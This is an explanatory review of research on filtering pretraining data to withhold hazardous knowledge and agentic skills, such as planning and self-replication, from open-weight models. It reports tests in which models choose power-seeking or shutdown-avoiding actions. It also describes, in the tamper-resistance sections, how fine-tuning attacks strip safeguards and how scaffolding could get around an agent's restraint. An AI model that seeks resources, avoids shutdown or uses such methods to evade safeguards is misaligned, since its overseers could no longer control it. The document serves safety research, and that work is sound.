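# Pretraining data filtering as a durable way to withhold agentic capabilities

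## What would it mean to withhold a skill by filtering training data?

Pretraining data filtering limits what an AI model can do by controlling what it learns from. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of text. If a developer removes the documents on a subject before training starts, the finished model should know little about that subject, even if a user later disables its safeguards. The best-known test is in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training.

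Nearly all such experiments have removed a body of knowledge. A harder question is whether filtering could also withhold agentic capability, meaning the ability to carry out tasks by choosing and executing many actions, usually with software tools. The two examples that matter most for safety are long-horizon planning, which means keeping a goal and adjusting the steps towards it over a long sequence of actions, and self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. A model with these abilities could do a lot of damage in pursuit of a bad goal, and a developer cannot control which goals a model ends up with after publishing it for anyone to download.

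### How developers train a language model

Training happens in stages, and a filter affects only the stages whose data it filters. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

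The basic case for filtering early is that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence for both claims in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Many developers then add a shorter stage called mid-training, or sometimes annealing. Mid-training has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that involves less data than the former and more than the latter. The mixture shifts from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers typically also reduce the size of each weight adjustment quickly during this stage, which helps to consolidate the new material. *A Survey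 on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts among the abilities that mid-training strengthens. Long-horizon planning probably depends on several of these, so anyone hoping to filter it out would have to examine the mid-training data closely as well.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a scoring signal rewards or penalises them. When the scores come from human preferences, the training mostly shapes how the model behaves, such as how helpful it is or what it refuses to do. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result, and reinforcement learning then makes the model better at the task itself.

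The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger pretraining runs. Filtering pretraining documents does not directly prevent a model from learning an ability by trial and error afterwards. Whether filtering could withhold an agent's skill therefore depends on how much of that skill comes from such practice and how much from text the model saw earlier.

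Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in software called scaffolding, which gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer and feeds the result of each action back to it. Anyone can write scaffolding, so a developer who wants to limit agents by limiting the model has to do it in the weights.

### What a release of weights hands over

Many commercial models run on machines the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people who can't afford that study such systems, adapt them to minority languages or keep sensitive data on their own computers.

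The same access lets a user easily drop every safeguard that sits outside the weights, such as a program that screens requests for dangerous content. Removing safeguards inside the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing, takes slightly more work, but a user can do it by fine-tuning the model further. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

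A developer also can't take back the release of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which deters casual misusers but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model must therefore build in any protections before release.

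### Knowledge, skill and disposition

Developers who want a safer model might try to limit its knowledge, skills or dispositions, which are easily confused. In driving, knowing what the road signs mean is knowledge. Being able to merge onto a busy motorway is a skill, which many people who have passed the theory test don't have yet. Keeping to the speed limit on an empty road at night is a disposition, meaning something a person tends to do, not just something they can do.

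Language models show the same differences. A model may hold a fact, such as which mutations help a virus to spread. It may have a skill, such as noticing that the fourth step of a software installation has failed, working out why and changing the remaining steps. It may also have a disposition, such as a tendency to refuse a request, or goal restraint, which is a tendency to pursue limited aims, stop when a task is done and not gather resources or influence beyond what the task needs.

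Researchers more often distinguish two categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, separates capabilities from propensities and counts both knowledge and skill as capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues contrast knowledge with propensities to explain why filtering seems to work on biology but not on toxic language. They conjecture that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity such as rudeness needs no precise information, and a model can learn it in many ways.

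Planning is a capability, like virology, but it appears in many kinds of documents. Recipes, repair manuals, detective novels and project reports all show people pursuing a goal through a series of steps. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that this kind of spread makes something hard to filter. If they are right, planning seems closer to rudeness than to virology, though the classification is not clear-cut. Self-replication might be easier to filter, since parts of it depend on fairly specific technical know-how.

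### The argument, step by step

The case for withholding agentic skills from open-weight models runs as follows.

1. Anyone who holds a released model's weights can retrain its goals.
2. A model that lacks a skill cannot use it, whatever its goals are.
3. Filtering has durably kept some kinds of knowledge out of models.
4. So filtering might durably keep agentic skills out of released models.

Filtering is attractive because the developer would no longer need to keep control of the model's goals. Someone could train the model to be as ambitious as they liked, and it would still lose track of a task after a few steps.

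The claim that goals can be retrained is empirical, and it is well supported by evidence that fine-tuning can undo trained restraint. The claim that a model cannot use a skill it lacks is nearly true by definition. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI that explains the biology study to general readers, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is little help to a bomber even if it never refuses. But this protection lasts only while the skill is missing, and a model can lack a skill at release and have it a week later. The filtered biology models answered questions well when given the relevant passage. An agent might likewise gain a missing skill from further training, written instructions or another model that has it.

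Whether filtering has durably kept knowledge out is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on how strictly one defines "durably". O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) spent only about 80 dollars on computing to restore what filtering had removed from their largest model, which works on protein sequences instead of English.

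The conclusion about agentic skills is an extrapolation that the earlier steps don't imply, which is why it is worded with "might". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats training data curation as a state-of-the-art method for making open models resist harmful retraining, but adds that nobody yet understands which types of capability it works for. Planning is spread through ordinary text, and models may learn it in post-training. Filtering it out could also make a model less useful. Casper and colleagues list as unresolved whether filtering can limit capabilities that are closely entwined with useful ones, and give offensive and defensive hacking as their example. Planning is, if anything, a harder case, because a model without virology can still do most of what most people want from it, but a model that cannot follow a plan would be a poor assistant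 for many ordinary jobs.

### What "durable" means

Filtering cannot withhold a skill permanently because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make undoing them onerous. EleutherAI makes a similar distinction. It does not expect filtering to provide tamper-robustness, which would mean withstanding fine-tuning on any amount of good data, but it hopes that tamper-resistance will be enough against people who have little data.

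The durability of a filter depends on how much data, computation or money it takes to bring the filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one on the subject that the filter removed. A filter is durable against a particular adversary if this takes more resources than the adversary is able or willing to commit. The same filter can be durable against a student with one graphics card but not against a company.

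Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal version. Let $\theta$ be the released weights and $\mathcal{A}$ an attack procedure, which fixes such things as the training algorithm and which weights it may change. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ be the model's average error on the attacker's examples after $t$ updates. The recovery time is the first moment at which the expected error falls to some chosen level $\epsilon$:

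$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

An attacker can choose among procedures, though, so a guarantee against a whole family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$ has to hold for the fastest of them:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

An experiment that tests one attack gives only an upper bound on durability, because another attack may recover the skill faster.

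Studies measure the recovery of a filtered skill in different units. Maiwald and colleagues count performance as "recovered" when the filtered model matches an unfiltered model of the same size on the same test, and they report the computing operations and dollars needed to reach that point. *DETER* (2026), which adds active suppression during pretraining to filtering, reports the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up. These units are hard to convert into one another, and the choice of unit can determine whether a safeguard looks strong. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long retraining runs in the biology study would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. The makers of that dataset reported spending over $200,000 on it and its test questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that attackers will be limited more by a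 lack of good data than by a lack of computing power.

The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a study of safeguards added after pretraining, points out that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker sees the result and then decides how long to train. Surviving a fixed number of updates is therefore weak evidence of durability unless the attacker has a reason to stop there. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this applies to their own figure of 10,000 updates, since somebody equipped to run a hundred can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

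Filtering can make a skill at most as hard to restore as training a new model without the filter. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) excludes adversaries willing to spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, since they could simply train a model without the safeguard. How close a filter comes to that limit for a given capability depends largely on how scarce the missing data is. Hazardous virology takes experts to write down, but examples of someone completing a long task are far easier to find, so restoring a planning skill may take less effort than the biology results would suggest.

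## Can restraint in a model's goals be locked into released weights?

Developers would have much less reason to withhold planning or self-replication skills if they could release a capable agent that did its task and stopped, and would keep doing so even after others retrained it. No developer knows how to build such a model. Outside researchers have repeatedly undone safeguards designed to survive tampering, usually with a modest amount of fine-tuning. But nobody has proved that every method must fail, and most of the experiments concern hazardous knowledge or a model's willingness to answer harmful requests, which may not behave like restraint in its goals.

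### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Developers usually teach restraint in post-training, so it matters how deeply that training changes the model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens inside a model when fine-tuning seems to remove an ability. The training might delete the ability, amplify a different one, or leave the ability intact and alter its output. To tell these apart, they used small artificial models whose abilities they knew exactly. They wrote a program directly into the weights of some and trained others on strings from an invented grammar.

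In one task, a model that could already count the letter *a* in a string had to learn to count the letter *b* from examples in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. The easiest solution is to keep counting *a* and add a constant. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuned models generally do something like this when they can reuse an existing ability. If $f$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes $g \circ f$, where $g$ is a small transformation that they call a "wrapper". The wrapper was often located in a few weights or neurons, and deleting those restored the old ability. A little more training on the original kind of data also restored it.

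These models are tiny, and the fine-tuning used much smaller weight adjustments than pretraining does, so heavier training might change more than the wrapper. But if large models work the same way, a model that has learned to stop when its task is done can still plan past that point, and anyone who wants it to only has to remove the wrapper. Someone could even remove it by accident, since Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task can be enough.

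### Training against a simulated attacker

Some researchers have tried to make the safeguard itself harder to remove. One early attempt was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced in 2024. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then repeats a loop. The training program fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, for 64 updates in the main experiments, and measures how unsafe the result is. It then goes back to the weights it had before the attack and changes them so that a similar attack would do worse next time. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

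$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack. The first term is small when the attacked model is still safe, the second is small when the model keeps its general abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between them.

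How well TAR works depends heavily on how it scores the attacked model. When its developers rewarded high error on the hazardous material, the attacker's error rose sharply for the first few updates and then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible next words, worked better and held up through the whole simulated attack.

TAR's reported results on hazardous knowledge were strong. Its developers tested it on WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for expert knowledge relevant to weapons. Guessing gives a score of 25%. An unprotected model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% on the biology questions. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after each of 26 fine-tuning attacks. The protected model also lost a good deal of unrelated knowledge, with its score on a broad exam falling from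 67.3% to 54.7%.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal, which is closer to goal restraint because it is a disposition. In the developers' own tests, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

The knowledge results were also fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated attacks from the original study with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. Just changing the seeds made TAR fail in some runs. They found the same weakness in RepNoise, a method that pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order of the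 examples, the worst of five runs in two of the settings scored almost as high for harmfulness as the undefended model.

An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so a safeguard that works on average may offer very little protection. Qi and colleagues compare evaluating a safeguard to rating a safe. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This rating is useful because it specifies both the attacker and the time. They think developers should make similarly limited claims about model safeguards, and they don't rule out that better versions of TAR or RepNoise will last longer.

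O'Brien and colleagues report that Che and colleagues (2025) also found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked nine earlier safeguards, including TAR and RepNoise, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. At the smallest learning rate, the TAR model still scored only 31% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 updates. At a rate ten times larger, which an attacker would choose instead, all nine models passed 60% within about 70 updates on average.

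Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards that suppress refusal but leave the harmful knowledge in place remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

Researchers are still working on better defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) compares RepNoise with a newer method, BECON. In one attack, BECON was steadier across three random seeds, with harmfulness scores between 25 and 27, while RepNoise's ranged from 16 to 44. The attack still got some harmful behaviour out of the model every time. It is also unclear how these results carry over to larger models. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that there seem to be no rigorous studies of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

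### Setting dispositions in pretraining

Post-training may be too late to instil lasting restraint. Restraint that a model learned during pretraining might be harder to remove. Ji and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this idea, having found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Filtering examples of bad behaviour out of pretraining data has had disappointing results. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that after safety fine-tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. Both suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

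O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of Maini's models, one filtered and one not, each with 1.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, for about 1,200 updates, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers to 250 new requests. Variants of the filtered model resisted only slightly better on average. When the researchers instead put examples of compliance into the prompt, without changing the weights, the filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered ones. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, helped more than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues caution that large models may behave differently, but the result fits their conjecture that propensities are hard to filter, since a model can learn to do as it is told from many kinds of harmless text.

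Adding good examples seems to work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training data about AI. One version was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. Others were trained on ordinary data plus a small share of invented documents in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can build it to serve either the developers' goals or the model's own. The bad option would always help with a wide range of goals, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, so these scenarios test goal restraint more closely than tests of toxic language do.

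The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action, before and after the same post-training. "Throughout" means that the invented documents made up about 1% of the data from beginning to end. "At the end" means that they made up half of a final billion tokens.

| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 35% |
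| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 46% |

The effect of the good examples clearly persisted through post-training, and it went beyond memorised answers. On a separate set of questions that had no matching documents written for them, the model given good examples throughout chose the bad action 10% of the time after post-training, compared with 29% for the ordinary model. Filtering had a much smaller lasting effect. The filtered model behaved much better than the ordinary one before post-training, but post-training closed most of the gap.

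However, surviving post-training is a much weaker test than surviving an attack. The post-training consisted of about 2 million ordinary conversations followed by training on preferences, and nobody designed it to remove restraint. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on more than 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates barely changed. That is reassuring for a company that wants to adapt a model to its own business, but it gives little evidence of whether restraint would survive training by someone who wants the model to seek power.

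The bottom rows of the table are a better guide to what such a person could do. Training the ordinary model on a billion extra tokens, half of them about badly behaved AI, raised its rate from 45% to 74%. Tice and colleagues put the computing cost of a whole training run, with more than 550 billion tokens, at about $35,000. At that price, the extra billion would cost less than $100. Other language models wrote the documents, and the researchers have published them. The experiment didn't include a model trained on good examples, which might have changed more slowly, but it would be surprising if the difference were enough to matter to a determined attacker. Even the post-training, which wasn't aimed at these scenarios, cut the rate for the model trained on bad examples throughout from 51% to 27%, so dispositions from pretraining can shift a long way.

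Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of unsafe data can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining didn't prevent this.

### Could any method work?

So no known method locks in a disposition. Whether any method could is a different matter, and the failures so far can't settle it.

No safeguard can cost more to undo than training a new model from scratch, so the question is whether a developer could make changing a model's goals nearly that expensive. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* contains the closest thing to an impossibility proof, which covers defences that work by slowing the attacker's training.

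Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the attacker has to take many small ones. For the best possible method of this kind on a well-behaved surface, the number of updates $k$ that guarantees an error within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

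where $L$ limits how sharply the surface can curve, and $\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|$ is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants. A defender can't do much about the distance, because a pretrained model already sits close to good solutions for most tasks. But a defender can increase $L$. Rosati and colleagues do this with a method called SpecDef, which multiplies the largest components of some weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The model answers exactly as before but becomes very slow to retrain.

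They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by making the model larger. The increase in size is only linear, so the defender can't make the attack impractical by strengthening the defense. SpecDef slows training on any kind of data, so this limit applies to goals as much as to knowledge.

The proof rests on two assumptions, so it isn't a general impossibility result. It assumes that the attacker knows enough to undo the defence, which not everyone who downloads a model will, and that the defence is equivalent to controlling the speed of training. The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of defence, and Rosati and colleagues say future work should look for them. Their later result is also narrow, showing only that removing information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

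There is still reason to expect goals to be harder to protect than hazardous knowledge, whatever the method. Examples of an AI system taking more resources than it needs are much easier to find than expert virology, and another model can generate more of them. A defence for goals would therefore have to work against an attacker with practically unlimited data.

### From refusal to goal restraint

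These studies don't show whether a model working as an agent would stay restrained. The tests of TAR, RepNoise and similar methods measured hazardous knowledge or refusal. Maini's models had learned from data without toxic text. Tice and colleagues asked their models about power and shutdown, but the models only had to pick one of two written options. Those models were too small to work as agents, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which is now common at leading developers. A model might choose the modest option in such a test and still overreach when it has a real task and tools.

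A direct test would start with an open-weight agent that reliably stops when its work is done. Attackers with a fixed budget would fine-tune it, and researchers would then give it long tasks and count how often it kept going after finishing or acquired accounts, money or computing power it didn't need. They would also check that it could still do the tasks, since an agent that has lost its skills will look restrained too. None of the studies above ran such a test.

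The result is hard to predict. A refusal usually comes in the first few words of an answer, so an attacker has only a narrow behavior to change. Restraint has to show up in many decisions over a long task, so it might be spread more widely through the weights and take more work to remove. But an attacker may not need to remove it. Scaffolding can restart the model each time it stops, with a slightly more ambitious objective and a record of its work so far. Each run could look to the model like an ordinary job with a sensible end, and restraint within each run would do little to limit what the whole series accomplishes.

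## How is a subject filtered out of training data, and what does the model then lack?

Even if nobody can lock good goals into a released model, a developer can still choose what the model learns. A filtered model should do badly on the target domain (the subject it should not learn) and still do well on the retained domain (the subjects the filter should leave alone). Subjects close to the target are the hardest to retain, since a filter aimed at bioweapons can easily remove ordinary biology too.

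Researchers have successfully filtered several technical subjects out of training data. Before anyone tries to restore the missing knowledge, the best filtered models score close to chance on the filtered subject and lose little other capability.

### Removing whole documents

To find text about biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, had collected. A large language model listed the technical terms in about 15,000 of them, then removed terms that had little to do with biological risk. The researchers also removed terms too common in ordinary biology papers. That left a blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly".

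A program then searched about 410 million documents for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents with very little computation, because looking up words doesn't require an AI model. The other 8.42% could go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. They used it to recover harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, but set the threshold so strictly that a score of just over 1% was enough to remove a document.

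The classifier played only a small part in the two main filtered models. For both, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist to filter the pretraining data, removing 8.42% of the documents. In mid-training, the "strong" filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of the documents, while the "weak" filter used the classifier and removed 4.96%. They also trained a version that used both steps throughout. Building and running the filter for that version added 0.83% to the computation used for training. About two-thirds of that increase came from using a large language model to prepare examples for the classifier.

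The filter used little compute partly because it was crude. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those in the target domain, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged there. Even after the classifier checked the flagged documents, the filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by Covid, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. A developer can accept losing harmless documents like these when the blocklist flags only 8% of all documents. It flags so few because virologists use words that hardly anyone else does.

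Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. Extra text replaced what the filter removed, so the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

### A test that a model could pass without knowing biology

WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three large language models that saw only the answers scored between 50% and 55%. A filtered model that knew no virology could therefore do well, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed to remove virology from the training data.

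The test has two harder versions. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without being shown the question, which leaves 868. The second gives the model each question without its options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length. This prevents the model from comparing the options. It also rules out questions with answers like "all of the above", which leaves 1,076.

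The correction mattered because the strongly filtered model scored 49% on the questions the researchers dropped and only 35% on the ones they kept. The table gives results on both harder versions, along with an average over four general tests of school subjects, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Biology, guessable questions dropped | Biology, answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
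| None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong: blocklist only | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak: classifier added in mid-training | 34% | 27% | 58% |
| Classifier used throughout | 35% | 26% | 57% |

When the models couldn't compare answers, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. They may have retained some knowledge or used shortcuts that the correction missed. Filtering barely changed their general scores.

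Training on exam-style text did not close the gap in biology scores between the filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had lowered scores by removing such text, leaving the models unused to the format. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist, and both gained about 2 points on biology.

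The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65% and 46% on the same two versions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can remove most of a modest amount of knowledge. Circuit breaking did about as well before any attack, so the case for filtering depends mainly on how well it works after one.

Besides removing documents, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding invented ones full of false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would displace right ones. Instead, the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit the remaining shortcuts.

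### A good classifier can make a bad filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers aimed to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of recognising it, from matching a list of names to giving a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written set of rules.

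Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost too much, so they tried using the small classifier first and Sonnet second. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They think the invented test documents may have been too different from real web pages.

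The small classifier worked better by itself. It cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary science, code and prose did not drop significantly, while the mathematics results were noisier. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the unfiltered model barely knew the subject and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

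It is hard to tell how well filtering works in leading commercial models. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the biology study, told Fortune that such companies "are incredibly secretive". O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

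### Removing single tokens

Filtering by whole documents is imprecise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classified a large collection of educational web pages and found that only 23% contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half the tokens in those pages were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text in other pages. Models can learn from small amounts of text like this. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

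Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the domain to filter out and biology as a closely related domain to retain. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show them.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because a word such as "virus" may refer to something in medicine in one sentence and in computing in another.

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features in an existing model.
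2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so as to catch a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.
3. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token. It was cheap enough to run on the whole collection.

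There are two ways to withhold a medical token. With loss masking, the training program ignores the model's error, or loss, on medical tokens when it adjusts the weights. The tokens stay in the input when the model predicts later words, so the text remains coherent, but the model may learn something about medicine from them as context. With token removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This keeps the token out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the text it learns from.

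When asked how adults usually get botulism, the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, gave different answers. The unfiltered model correctly answered that it comes from food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The document-filtered model also identified food as the source but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The one trained with token removal described botulism as a kind of cell division.

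On two medical exams, all the filtered models scored close to chance. In other subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model, apart from a slight loss in biology with token filtering. Rathi and Radford also varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, in models with 521 million weights. When the two methods reduced performance in medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering.

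A filtered model can still recognize medical questions. When a model filtered by token removal and an unfiltered model were given the same training to refuse medical questions and answer others, the filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It was worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing subjects within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse medical questions but not to make finer distinctions.

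Filtering is sensitive to classifier errors and timing. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some of its other abilities. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer needs to start filtering early.

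### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The most striking number from the token experiments is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Suppose a developer uses an amount of computation $C_f$ to train a filtered model. Its loss on medical text will be fairly high. An unfiltered model could reach the same loss with a smaller amount of computation, $C_b$. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest model, Rathi and Radford estimate that $S$ was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. By this estimate, the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

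The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little a model learns about medicine from text that isn't medical. An attacker would fine-tune the model on medical text, which is far more efficient, so restoring the subject wouldn't take 7,000 times as much computation.

The ratio also makes the difference in loss look bigger than it is, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose that ten times as much computation cuts the loss by 10%. A 30-fold slowdown would then mean a loss about 17% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher. That is still a large gap for a language model, as the answers about botulism suggest.

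The 7,000-fold figure is probably less reliable than the trend. Rathi and Radford estimated $C_b$ from a line fitted to the results of unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With their training recipe, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model needed about 900 times as much as the smallest. A slowdown that large therefore seems to require extending the line to a model smaller than any of these.

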